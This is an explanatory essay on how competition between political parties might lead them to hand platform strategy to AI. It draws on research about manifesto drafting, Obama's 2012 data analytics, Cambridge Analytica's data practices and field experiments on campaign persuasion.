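# How electoral competition could push parties to delegate platform strategy to AI

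## What a party platform is and what handing it to AI would mean

A party platform is the set of policy positions and priorities that a political party campaigns on. Parties in Britain and many other countries call it a manifesto. Most parties publish it as a single document before an election. Journalists and voters use it to compare the parties, candidates draw their talking points from it, and the winner starts governing with it as a plan. Very few people read a whole platform, and its content reaches voters mainly through speeches and news coverage.

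*Party manifestos and political representation* (Braun and Carteny, 2026) distinguishes two things that researchers measure in a platform: the party's positions and the emphasis it gives each issue. A party can change one without the other, for example by keeping its immigration policy word for word but moving it from page 3 to page 60. Platform strategy means choosing positions and emphasis to win votes, and so far people have made these choices.

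Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can write and answer questions. They can already do much of the work of preparing a platform, such as summarising polls, drafting policies and estimating how a given voter would react. Parties compete for votes, so they tend to adopt methods with a reputation for winning them. This competition might push parties, through a series of steps that each seem sensible, from using a model to word their leaflets to letting it decide what they stand for.

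### Who settles a platform today

The people who write a platform are usually not the people who approve it. Braun and Carteny note that a small group of specialists drafts the platform, and a party congress then discusses and approves it.

*A glimpse into the world of party platform design* (Policy Options, 2020), by political scientist Jared Wesley and Renze Nauta, a former policy director to two Canadian opposition leaders, describes how parties draft their platforms. A platform director leads the writing, consulting candidates, elected members, friendly interest groups and economists over months or years. Pollsters report which issues matter to voters and on which of them voters trust the party. The director may include resolutions that members passed at conventions if they fit the campaign's narrative, and may drop the rest. Communications staff rework the text, and strategists test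 it in focus groups and surveys until weeks or days before release. In 2015 the Liberals also used an app on which people picked their favourite policies. Once the leader has approved the platform, hardly anyone outside the inner circle can change it. A party that brought in an AI model would be adding another source of vote-seeking advice to a process that already has many.

Britain's Labour Party involves an unusually wide range of people in approving its manifesto. The manifesto has to pass a "Clause V" meeting, named after a section of the party's rulebook. LabourList's *Labour Party manifesto 2024* (2024) lists the shadow cabinet, the national executive, the Scottish and Welsh leaders and 11 trade union members among the participants. PoliticsHome (2024) reported that the Conservatives leave both drafting and approval to a small group of officials.

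Many people can attend a platform meeting without having much influence over the platform. At Labour's meeting in June 2024, participants handed in their phones, had two hours to read numbered copies, and spent four and a half hours going through the text. PoliticsHome's *Labour Manifesto Finalised But Left-Wing Angry About Leadership's Policy Vetos* (2024) quotes one participant as saying "Everything nodded through." The complaints came from the party's left, which had lost the argument, so they should be given somewhat less weight. But the meeting did endorse the manifesto even though the union Unite withheld its endorsement.

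In the United States, a presidential candidate can take over the writing of the party's platform. Party activists traditionally write the Republican platform, but in 2024 Donald Trump's campaign imposed a 16-page text that, for the first time in 40 years, left out the explicit basis for a national abortion ban. The campaign wanted to give Democrats less to attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Republicans move at Trump’s behest to change how they will oppose abortion* (2024), and Trump had blamed strict anti-abortion positions for the party's weak results in 2022. WBUR (2024) reported that a small team wrote the document and Trump edited it himself, without the usual debate among delegates.

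Ordinary members seldom get a direct vote. Poguntke, Scarrow and Webb (2025), in *Party leadership selection and party leaders’ powers*, scored parties from 0 to 5 on how far they put manifestos, single policies and the choice of parliamentary candidates to a ballot of members or supporters. Three-quarters of the parties scored 0 or 1, and parties were less willing to hold ballots on policy than on the choice of leaders or candidates. A ballot also gives members less control than it may seem to. Von dem Berge and Poguntke (2017), in *Varieties of Intra-Party Democracy*, point out that people in an assembly can bargain over the text, whereas a mass ballot only lets them vote yes or no on wording that others have already fixed.

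*Do more inclusive parties change less?* compares 47 parties in 10 countries between 1995 and 2019 and finds that more internally democratic parties, where members have more power, change their programmes less. An AI model that recommends a new position is most useful to a leader who is free to adopt it, so delegation seems more likely to start in leader-run parties.

### Five levels of decision

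"Using AI in a campaign" covers decisions of very different weight:

1. Whom to contact: which doors to knock on, and who sees an advertisement.
2. How to word a message: the subject line, the phone script, the tone for a given audience.
3. Which issues to stress: whether the party talks about hospitals or borders, and what comes first in the platform.
4. Which positions to take: whether the party supports a wealth tax, a new railway or an abortion ban.
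5. Which promises to trade away in office: what the party gives up to a coalition partner or a tight budget.

Contact and wording are matters of delivery, so a party can hand both to AI and still stand for exactly what its people decided. Choosing issues and positions is platform strategy itself. Parties trade promises after the vote, but they still draw on the platform. Van der Does and Statsch observe in *How Do They Do It?* that manifestos serve as bargaining material when parties form a coalition. A party that had used a model to rank its promises by the votes they brought in would enter those talks with a list of which ones to drop.

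The levels overlap. If tests show that messages about fairness beat messages about growth, the campaign has a reason to talk about fairness, and a result about wording becomes a choice of issue. According to earlier research that *Do more inclusive parties change less?* draws on, changes of emphasis also attract less notice than changes of position and so harm a party less. That makes emphasis the easiest part of platform strategy for a model to influence without anyone having agreed to it.

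Campaign firms already routinely use AI to deliver campaign messages. But the clearest case of an AI-generated platform is the Synthetic Party, which a Danish artist collective founded in 2022. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* describes it as "more of an art project than a popular movement".

### Advice, default and delegation

Whether a model "decides" anything depends on what people do with its output. The output is advice if they weigh it against other considerations and make up their own minds, and a default if it stands unless somebody objects. Delegation begins when the output determines the decision and people approve it without reassessing it. An observer can tell which of these applies in a party by counting how often its people overrule the model and by asking those who approved a decision for their own reasons.

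| | How often people overrule the model | What reasons they can give |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Often | Their own, which they could defend without the model |
| Default | Sometimes | Their own where they objected, patchy elsewhere |
| Delegation | Almost never | The model's, or none |

Neither test is enough alone. A committee may accept every recommendation because it agrees with each one, and its members should then be able to defend the policies to a hostile interviewer. But people can also repeat reasons they were given, and an LLM can write as many as they ask for. A stricter test is to have the committee record its choice and reasons before it sees the model's.

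Engineers have drawn up similar scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort AI agents, meaning systems that act as well as answer, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that the level is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. If they are right, better models do not by themselves force a party to delegate. But such a scale describes what the design permits, and a campaign team that can reject any of the agent's proposals may never reject one in practice.

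Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School have measured how readily people accept a chatbot's answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes their three experiments, in which more than 1,300 participants solved reasoning puzzles designed to trip up intuition. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people working alone, participants who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Their confidence rose even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a difference of only 13 points.

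Choosing a platform differs from solving a puzzle in ways that could make people either more or less likely to overrule an AI's wrong answers. When Shaw and Nave added incentives for accuracy and immediate feedback, participants overruled wrong answers far more often. Party strategists have plenty of incentives, but they lack immediate feedback. They see the result only once, after the election, and never learn how a different platform would have done.

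### The argument in four premises

The case that competition could lead parties to delegate platform strategy rests on four premises:

1. AI wins votes: a party that uses it does better than the same party would have done without it.
2. Rivals notice the gain and copy the method.
3. The gain extends to positions as well as delivery.
4. Human approval becomes a formality.

Any of these steps can fail without the others failing. If AI helps only with delivery, it will write leaflets for platforms that people chose. If AI helps with positions but leaders keep challenging its advice, it remains an adviser, perhaps a very influential one. Rivals need only believe that the method works to copy it, so proof that AI wins few votes would weaken the argument but not refute it. Approval was already close to a formality at Labour's 2024 meeting, without any AI involved, but the people there could blame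 the leadership, and the leadership could explain what it wanted.

The argument extends a broader one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which holds that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. These systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI takes over that labour and thought, institutions have less need to keep people content, and the deliberate steering weakens too.

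Kulveit and colleagues describe how a company that keeps strict human oversight falls behind competitors that hand decisions over to AI. The reasons they give for states to adopt AI are geopolitical competition, administrative efficiency and control, since AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build power bases of their own or challenge authority. They do not include competition between parties. The closest they come is describing politicians who "ostensibly make the decisions" while looking to AI for advice on which laws to pass.

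The four premises apply reasoning about firms to parties, but the analogy is imperfect. A firm sees its sales every day and can go bankrupt, while a party gets election results only every few years, can't fully explain them, and usually survives defeat. Competition between parties should therefore select methods more slowly than competition between firms does, and more by reputation than by results.

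Kulveit and colleagues count voting among the ways people keep states in line, yet here competition for votes pushes parties to hand decisions to AI. A model that finds the platform most voters prefer would make democracy work better if votes accurately reflected what people want done. But Braun and Carteny caution that several factors besides a comparison of policies shape how people vote, and a model searching for votes will exploit those factors as readily as any other.

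Not every handover is a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it, so temporary delegation does not qualify. A party that follows a model through one election can change its mind before the next, though this gets harder once it has let go of the staff who knew how to do the work.

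### How to measure votes won

A party's vote share is its percentage of the votes, and its margin is its lead over its rival in percentage points. Suppose a party trails by 49,000 votes to 51,000, so its share is 49% and its margin is minus 2 points. If 1,000 of the rival's voters switch to the party, the race is tied, with the party's share up one point and its margin up two. The party would need 2,000 supporters who would otherwise have stayed home to get the same tie, because each adds a vote without taking one from the rival.

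Campaigns try to change both how people vote and whether they vote. A persuasion effect is the change in vote choice or opinion that a message causes, and a turnout effect is the change that a contact causes in the share of people who vote. Both are measured in percentage points, but effects of the same size can change the margin by very different amounts. Among 10,000 people who are all going to vote, a one-point persuasion effect switches 100 votes, which moves the margin by 200 if every convert comes from the rival. Among 10,000 people who may not vote, 70% of whom favour the party, a one-point turnout effect brings out 100 more voters, roughly 70 for the party and 30 against, for a net gain of 40. In an election with 100,000 voters, those gains are about 0.2 and 0.04 points of margin. An effect among the people contacted is always larger than its effect on the result, unless the campaign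 contacts everybody.

The best way to find such effects is a randomised experiment. The campaign randomly divides a list of voters into two groups and contacts only one. Because the groups were formed at random, any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce must come from the contact. Researchers can measure turnout from official records where these show who voted, but the ballot is secret, so they have to ask people about their vote choice. Small effects require large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point effect on an evenly split choice, at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experimenter needs about 39,000 people in each group.

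A party can run this test on a letter or a phone script as often as it can afford to, but not on its national platform, because every voter gets the same platform and there is no comparison group that was offered a different one. Evidence on positions has to come from surveys about hypothetical platforms or from comparisons between real elections, and both need assumptions that random assignment makes unnecessary.

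## What data analysis did for Obama in 2012 and what Cambridge Analytica claimed

Two presidential elections did the most to give data analysis its reputation for winning votes. Barack Obama won re-election in 2012 with a campaign that used computers to score individual voters. When Donald Trump won four years later, his contractors included Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that said it could target people by personality. Campaign staff and journalists often treat data as essential to such victories, but *Data campaigning* (Baldwin-Philippi, 2019) describes the academic research as more mixed. The Obama case is much better documented, because the campaign ran large experiments and several of its staff later explained what they had done.

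### From the voter file to a score

American campaigns start from the voter file, a public list of registered voters with their names, addresses and the elections in which they voted. Obama's analysts added census figures, local election results, the campaign's own lists of donors and volunteers, and data from consumer companies. The most valuable thing campaigns bought was usually a working phone number, though the press emphasized the consumer data. Tom Bonier of TargetSmart, a Democratic data firm, told The Intercept (2015) that simple facts such as age, gender, ethnicity and party registration were the most predictive.

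The campaign then phoned a sample of voters and asked whom they supported. In 2008, Obama's first presidential campaign conducted 5,000 to 10,000 short interviews a week in each battleground state (a state that either side could win), plus 1,000 longer ones, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Obama’s Team Used Big Data to Rally Voters* (2012). Analysts looked for patterns linking the answers to the information on file, and used the patterns to estimate what everyone else would have said. If 70 out of 100 respondents with a certain profile backed Obama, other voters with that profile would get a support score of about 70. Ethan Roeder of the Obama data team calls such a model "an opinion poll that has been extrapolated to the individual level" (*The role of Data on the Obama Re‐Elect*, 2012).

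| Score | What it estimates | Main evidence behind it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The chance that a voter prefers Obama | Survey calls | Choosing whom to register and bring out to vote |
| Turnout | The chance that a voter will vote at all | Past voting, plus survey calls | Finding supporters who might stay at home |
| Persuadability | How likely a conversation is to move a voter towards Obama | A randomised experiment | Choosing whom to persuade, and where to advertise |

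Support scores were accurate for large groups. Before the polls closed in 2012, officials in Hamilton County, Ohio, released the names of 103,508 people who had voted early. The campaign had scored 56.4% of them as more likely than not to have chosen Obama, and he got 56.6% of their votes. The scores were less informative about individuals. A voter with a support score of 50 might be torn between the parties, or might be someone the campaign knew very little about.

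Predicting a vote is also different from changing it. A campaign can know that a woman in Ohio has an even chance of voting for Obama without knowing whether a phone call would help, do nothing or annoy her, so the persuadability score needed an experiment as well as a survey.

### From scores to calls, visits and advertisements

Roeder describes how a state team used scores to direct volunteers. A data director and the other state leaders first worked out how many votes they needed to win. They estimated how many volunteers they could recruit and how many voters those volunteers could reach, and decided how to divide the effort between registering voters, persuading them and getting them to the polls. After that, they used the scores to draw up lists of people to contact. The volunteers recorded each conversation, and the analysts used these records to update the scores.

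The Intercept reports that in Ohio in 2012, likely Democrats with low turnout scores received little or no contact. People who aren't contacted have no chance to tell a volunteer what they care about, so choosing whom to contact can affect which concerns a campaign hears.

Television was harder to target because campaigns knew a lot about voters but little about what each of them watched. According to MIT Technology Review, Obama's campaign gave a list of persuadable voters to the research firm Rentrak, which matched it to cable companies' billing records and returned the viewing histories without names. Software called the Optimizer then divided the day into 96 quarter-hours on 60 channels and calculated which slots offered the most persuadable viewers per dollar. As a result, the campaign ran 68 advertisements in one week in Dothan, Alabama, whose stations reached only about 9,000 voters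 across the border in Florida, most of whom had voted Republican in 2008. Romney's analysts noticed the purchases but could not explain them.

Buying television slots according to a computer's ranking is fairly close to delegation, at least if staff rarely overrule the ranking. For other decisions, the campaign used analysis more as advice. In October 2012 its figures showed Romney's lead in the Green Bay area of Wisconsin growing from one or two points to between six and nine, and nobody could see an obvious reason. Staff decided how to respond. They ran an advertisement attacking Romney over outsourcing and asked for rallies by Obama and Bill Clinton.

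The campaign also ran experiments to test its messages. It sent randomly chosen voters a series of four mailings on one theme, sent other voters a different series, and surveyed them afterwards to see whose opinions had changed. Its arguments about Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, were more persuasive to people aged 45 to 65 than to people already old enough to use it. Messages about equal pay and women's health worked best on voters with support scores of only 20 to 40, who looked like Republicans in the campaign's data. The campaign responded with a set of mailings solely about women's issues, aimed at conservative voters who disagreed with their party on those issues.

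Here the analysis influenced which issues the campaign stressed to selected audiences, as well as contact and wording. But Obama already supported equal pay and had signed his health-care law, so the campaign was using the experiments to choose among his existing positions. Its overall theme, that Obama would fight for the middle class, came from more traditional research. Pollsters had asked voters to keep diaries about their lives and found a great deal of disappointment with the economy.

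### The experiment behind the persuasion score

David Nickerson, a political scientist, was the campaign's director of experiments. His paper *Persuasion and Persistence* describes a test of whether volunteers could change people's minds by phone, which few campaigns had dared to let them try. The campaign drew a sample of 750,000 registered voters with working landlines in 19 states. It matched them in pairs on up to 13 traits, including age, location and voting history, and randomly picked one person in each pair to call. Between 23 January and 24 February 2012, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls, using a script about restoring security to the middle class.

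An outside call centre, whose staff did not know about the experiment, then surveyed members of both groups two to five days after the volunteers had tried to call. Among respondents who named a candidate, 48.1% of those assigned a call supported Obama, compared with 46.0% of those who were not, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. Volunteers had spoken to only 38% of the respondents assigned a call. If the calls had no effect on people the volunteers did not reach, the whole difference came from that 38%. Nickerson estimates the effect on them at 5.3 points, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 9 points.

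People who answer surveys are also easier to reach by phone. Across the full list, volunteers reached only 16% of the numbers they tried. If the calls worked equally well on everyone they reached, Obama's support across that list would have risen by slightly more than 0.8 points.

The effect faded over the next few months. Six to ten weeks after the calls, 2,575 of the original respondents answered an automated survey. The estimated effect on those reached was then 5.0 points, compared with 6.1 points for similar respondents at the start, so about 80% of it seemed to remain. But the sample was too small to distinguish the later estimate from zero by itself. A survey at 12 to 16 weeks found no effect, although it was also imprecise. The election was more than eight months after the last call, so the experiment itself probably won Obama very few votes.

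As a result, the field department, which ran the volunteers and had been facing budget cuts, got more money than planned. The analysts also looked for traits that distinguished the voters who had responded best and built the persuadability score from those traits. They used it to target television, online advertising and volunteers' calls.

The experiment is good evidence that volunteers can persuade people in February of an election year, while the other party is still choosing its candidate. It is much weaker evidence that the score identified the voters who were easiest to persuade. The effect was already uncertain overall, and estimates for particular kinds of voter are less certain because each relies on fewer people. As one check, the campaign found that people with high scores more often told pollsters they were undecided, but a call won't necessarily win over an undecided voter. A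 direct test would have randomly assigned volunteers to call either voters chosen by the score or voters chosen in the old way, and compared the votes gained.

### Whether Obama's campaign beat Romney's on turnout

In places, the American electoral system comes close to an experiment no one could run, in which some voters are randomly assigned to receive a whole presidential campaign and others to receive none. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins it, so campaigns ignore safe states and concentrate on a few close ones. Television markets, however, cross state borders. In 2012, viewers of Boston stations in New Hampshire, a battleground, saw the same news and political advertising as viewers in safely Democratic Massachusetts, but only those in New Hampshire had both campaigns phoning them, writing to them and knocking on their doors.

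*Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2016) used this to estimate the combined effect of all that contact. Enos and Fowler had turnout records for almost every eligible voter in the country and the Romney campaign's figures on how many contacts it attempted in each state. It attempted the most in Nevada, with about five phone calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and half a door knock per eligible voter. The Obama campaign ranked the states in much the same order. Among people in the same television market, turnout was 7 to 8 percentage points higher in the most heavily targeted states than in states with no such effort. The average effect across the nine battleground states was about 4 points, and Enos and Fowler estimate that the two campaigns together brought out 2.6 million people who would not otherwise have voted.

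Broadcast advertising can't explain the gap because voters on both sides of the border share television markets, and the effects of internet advertising appear small, so the ground campaign is the most likely cause. One contact typically raises turnout by about a percentage point or less, so the result implies that many contacts with the same person add up. Voters in battleground states might also be more eager to vote simply because the race is close. But Enos and Fowler show that turnout on the two sides of the border was about the same in 2010, and that people in battleground states expressed no more interest in politics than others in early 2012. These checks count against that explanation, but they predate the autumn of 2012, when excitement about a close race would be greatest.

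Enos and Fowler then compared the two parties. Campaigning raised turnout by 10.8 points in the group they predicted to be most Democratic and by 11.3 points in the most Republican one. Obama's much larger analytics team therefore produced no visible advantage in turnout, and the two campaigns' efforts would largely have cancelled out. But the comparison is crude because Enos and Fowler predicted party support from race, gender and income alone, whereas the Obama campaign designed its scores to find supporters whom those categories miss.

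Aaron Strauss, a data specialist who worked for the Democrats' congressional campaign in 2012, came to a different conclusion in *The Obama campaign won GOTV gold in the 2012 campaign games* (2014). (GOTV stands for "get out the vote".) He used independents as a baseline, assuming that neither side was trying to bring them out. He found that, among people less likely than average to vote, campaigning raised turnout by 1.7 points for Democrats and 0.6 points for Republicans. He puts Obama's net gain in Florida at 35,000 votes, about half the winning margin there.

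The disagreement is partly about what to hold constant. Strauss compared people with similar predicted chances of voting. Enos and Fowler (2014) reply in *The surprising parity of the 2012 ground game* that these predictions differ systematically between targeted and untargeted states, which could make the total effect look too small and Obama's advantage too large. Strauss thinks their larger figure includes the accumulated effect of living in a battleground for years. The similar turnout in 2010 counts against that, though a midterm election is an imperfect guide to a presidential one.

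Other researchers studied the ground campaign through its field offices. Obama had 786 to Romney's 284, according to Washington Monthly's *The Ground Game in 2012* (2013). John Sides and Lynn Vavreck compared counties, controlling for advertising, demographics and Obama's 2008 result. Sides reported in Washington Monthly that Obama's vote share was about 0.3 points higher in counties where he had one office and 0.6 points higher where he had two or more. Romney's offices had about half that effect, though the estimate is less certain. Without any offices, Obama would have received an estimated 248,000 fewer votes nationwide and narrowly lost Florida. In *When placed strategically, campaign field offices can be very important* (2014), Darr and Levendusky credit the offices with up to half of Obama's margin in some places.

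Offices are a rough measure, since volunteers often phone voters in other counties and states. Campaigns also choose where to open them, and Obama's tended to be in Democratic areas, so some of the apparent effect may be due to the areas rather than the offices. Even by the estimates most favourable to the offices, Obama would have won the presidency without them. Florida was the last state to declare, after the national result was already clear.

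Sides also calculated what it would have taken to win Ohio on turnout alone. Obama won the state by 166,272 votes. Even if each face-to-face visit raised a supporter's chance of voting by 9 percentage points, the largest effect experiments have found, volunteers would have needed to meet 1.8 million people, a third of the state's voters. At a more typical 2.5 points, they would have needed to meet about 6.7 million, more people than voted in Ohio.

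### What the analysis itself was worth

These turnout studies measure everything the campaigns did on the ground, so they don't isolate the effect of the analysts' work. Obama had more than 4,000 paid staff, as well as volunteers from 2008 who could already make nearly a million calls a week in January. As president, he controlled his party's organisation for four years and had no serious rival for the nomination, so his team could start building its databases long before Republicans had chosen a candidate. Romney's data unit was less than a tenth the size of Obama's and had far less time. Some of the apparent benefit of good analysis therefore came from incumbency.

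Roeder describes data as a "force multiplier" for staff, offices and volunteers, and says Obama won because he was the better candidate. He had little reason to play down his own team's work. If data is a multiplier, better targeting gains no votes for a campaign whose calls and visits don't change whether or how anyone votes.

Nickerson told The Intercept that nobody could quantify the value that big data added in 2012, but that better-targeted persuasion could account for 17,000 votes in a large state like Florida. That figure comes from a hypothetical calculation. Suppose 8.5 million people vote, and a campaign's message wins over 2 in every 100 of those who receive it, which is a generous assumption. A campaign that tries to contact everybody, and reaches half of them, gains 85,000 votes. Now suppose the campaign has scores that sort voters into five equal groups by how they respond:

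- The most responsive group reacts three times as strongly as the average voter.
- The next group reacts twice as strongly, and the one after that reacts like the average voter.
- The fourth group does not react at all.
- The last group turns against the candidate, at the same rate as the average voter is won over.

The campaign does best by contacting only the first three groups. If it again reaches half of the people it tries, it gains 102,000 votes, 17,000 more. Those 17,000 votes all come from not contacting people whom a message would have put off. They amount to 0.2% of the votes cast and less than a quarter of Obama's actual margin of 74,309 in Florida.

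Under the same assumptions, scores help a poor campaign much more than a rich one. A campaign that can reach only a fifth of voters gains 34,000 votes if it picks them at random and 102,000 if it picks the most responsive fifth. Poor campaigns are also the least able to pay for analysts and databases, at least at 2012 prices.

Data analysis thus plausibly gained Obama a fraction of a point in 2012, on top of a large and expensive ground operation. Sides attributes the result to an economy that favoured Obama and to the campaigns' roughly equal resources, over a billion dollars each. Republicans still studied Obama's methods closely afterwards. As The Intercept points out, a firm that keeps its models secret can take credit for a victory whether or not it contributed anything, and Cambridge Analytica was well placed to do so.

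### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

Cambridge Analytica, run by Alexander Nix, was an offshoot of the British company SCL Elections. Its best-known offer was psychographic targeting, which means choosing messages to suit a voter's personality. To promote the same gun policy, a campaign might show an anxious voter an advertisement about burglary and a more traditional voter one about family hunting trips.

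The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described in a complaint how the company got its data. The FTC (2019) alleged that in late 2013 or early 2014, Nix and his colleagues learned of research at the University of Cambridge showing that Facebook profiles could be used to predict people's scores on the OCEAN scale, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Aleksandr Kogan, the developer they worked with, had a Facebook app that asked users personality questions and collected some of their profile data. The FTC said users had been falsely told that the app would not collect identifying information.

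The app also took data about its users' Facebook friends. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports that 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which collected information on another 50 to 65 million. That is at least 185 people who hadn't taken the quiz for each person who had.

The method was broadly the same as Obama's, with the quiz replacing the survey calls and Facebook profiles replacing the voter file. Analysts could look for links between quiz answers and profiles among the people who had taken the quiz, and then estimate the personalities of everyone else. Obama's campaign had also searched its supporters' Facebook networks for friends it wanted to reach. But Obama's analysts were predicting how people would vote or respond to a call, which is what a campaign wants to know. A personality score is useful only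 if it is accurate for people who never took the quiz and if messages matched to personality win more votes than ordinary ones.

### What the inquiries established

The misuse of data is well established. In December 2019 the FTC ruled unanimously that Cambridge Analytica had used deception to collect personal information from Facebook users. The company had filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case, so the FTC's rules allowed it to treat the alleged facts as true. Nix and Kogan settled and had to destroy the data they had collected. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier privacy order. These cases concerned what the companies told users and did with their data, so the FTC did not have to decide whether any votes had changed.

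Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, launched an investigation in 2017 that covered the company's political work. In October 2020 it wrote to a House of Commons committee about the investigation (ICO, 2020). City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* quotes the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, as finding no further evidence to change her view that the company was "not involved in the EU referendum campaign in the UK". But she criticised its poor handling of data, which DIGIT reports would probably have led to further action if the company had not closed in May 2018.

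Denham's letter also undermined the idea that the company had a secret technique. She wrote that it had used, "in the main, well recognised processes using commonly available technology", a phrase that appears in the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). That headline goes too far. Ian Lucas, a former MP, objected to such readings at the time in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020), which takes the same letter as confirmation that unlawfully obtained Facebook data was used in support of Trump in 2016. The two findings are compatible, since the company could have stayed out of the referendum, used improperly obtained data in the United States, and still had no more effect on voters than any other consultancy.

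Investigators also had an incomplete view of the American side. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's internal communications because British authorities had seized them. Denham told a House of Commons committee that the senators had never asked her office for the evidence.

The inquiries therefore provide little evidence about whether psychographic targeting won votes. Testing that would require comparing voters who received messages matched to their personality with similar voters who received ordinary ones, and neither a privacy ruling nor a client's victory provides that comparison. The company also offered help only with contacting voters and wording messages. Even if its claims had been true, it would have helped Trump promote his positions more effectively, but it would not have chosen them.

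## How many votes targeted and AI-written messages move

Most experiments on campaign messages from before parties had chatbots found that a letter, a phone call or an advertisement changes very few votes. Recent experiments with AI have produced much larger changes of opinion, but mostly among paid participants who agreed to a long conversation.

### What ordinary campaign contact achieves

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns tried to persuade voters, and added nine studies of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect on vote choice of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% range from minus 0.29 to plus 0.55. That average is about one voter in 800, and the top of the range is about one in 175.

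The average depends heavily on one large mailing experiment, which found an effect of almost exactly zero. Evidence on personal contact was much weaker, as eight earlier estimates averaged minus 2 points but were too imprecise to rule out a positive effect. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a canvassing organisation, on nine studies of doorstep conversations in 2015 and 2016. The average effect on the voters canvassers spoke to was again zero, even though hardly any of those voters had received another such visit.

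The measured effect of campaign contact depends heavily on timing. When campaigns contacted people more than two months before the election and surveyed them straight away, support rose by about 2 points on average, though with a wide margin of error. The increase no longer appeared in surveys taken closer to the election. A telephone experiment by the Obama campaign in February 2012 showed the same pattern.

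Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election have a party label and months of news coverage to go on. By October most of them have heard every argument they are going to take in, and they can use the label to judge which candidate is closer to their views. The results for ballot measures support this. In those votes, people decide on a proposal with no party label on the ballot, and campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points.

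The main exception in general elections occurs when a candidate takes unusually unpopular positions and opponents spend heavily to find the voters who would object. Working America ran large experiments early in the 2016 campaign to learn which groups responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those groups. Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. That gain is much larger than any of the average effects. But the method found persuadable groups only in some elections, and few campaigns can afford it.

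All of these figures concern messages about positions a candidate already holds. Kalla and Broockman leave open what would happen if the candidate changed her positions, but think this may well affect results. If they are right, a party that can't win more votes with leaflets has a reason to consider changing its platform.

Practitioners object that the experiments test too little advertising to show an effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole campaign. In the eight months before the 2020 presidential election, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media advertising against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. It targeted about 2 million voters who followed politics little and had mid-range support scores. The experiment randomly excluded 287,735 of them from the campaign, and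 the rest received an average of 754 advertisements each.

The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout (−0.06 percentage points). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, and the difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare people by party registration, but used support scores instead because registration was missing for 72% of the sample.

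If everyone the advertising brought to the polls chose Biden, and everyone it kept at home would have chosen Trump, the campaign would have gained about 3,100 votes of margin across five states, at a cost of nearly $2,900 per vote. This estimate covers the nearly 890,000 people in the two groups who were sent the advertising. The advertisements may also have switched some votes, which the experiment could not detect because it did not measure vote choice. It is still a very strong test of whether heavy online advertising can transform turnout.

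### Why targeting on more traits soon stops helping

Sending everyone the same advertisement might hide larger effects on particular people. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in 2022 for two campaigns, one about an immigration bill and one about universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people first watched one of many video advertisements or, in a control group, read basic facts about the policy. The researchers trained a model on the results to predict which video would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants a video chosen by the model, a video chosen at random, or the single video that had done best overall.

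When based on one trait, such as a person's party, the model's choices were 70% more effective than the single best video. Adding up to three more traits brought no further gain. The advantage differed a lot between the two campaigns. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro-targeting*, targeting more than doubled the immigration campaign's effect.

Targeting voters by more traits soon stops helping. Targeting can only work if people respond differently to the same message, and those differences seem fairly small. An advertisement that persuades young women usually persuades older men too. In the United States, knowing a voter's party also tells a campaign much of what it would learn from other traits, because opinions on most issues now line up closely with party.

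Targeting smaller groups also quickly leaves too little data on each one. Suppose a campaign tests ten advertisements on 20,000 people, 2,000 per advertisement. If it splits them between two parties, it has about 1,000 people from each party for every advertisement. Splitting them further by sex, four age groups and five regions creates 80 groups, with about 25 people per group and advertisement. With so few people, the advertisement that seems to work best in a group probably does so by chance. A statistical model can use data from similar groups, but it then treats those groups as alike, which fine targeting was supposed to avoid.

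David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, points out that online sellers can keep adjusting their targeting based on what people buy, while campaigns get little reliable feedback of that kind.

Tappin and colleagues also tried choosing a different issue for each person, which is closer to platform strategy. This worked better than picking issue advertisements without testing, but no better than showing everybody one well-tested advertisement.

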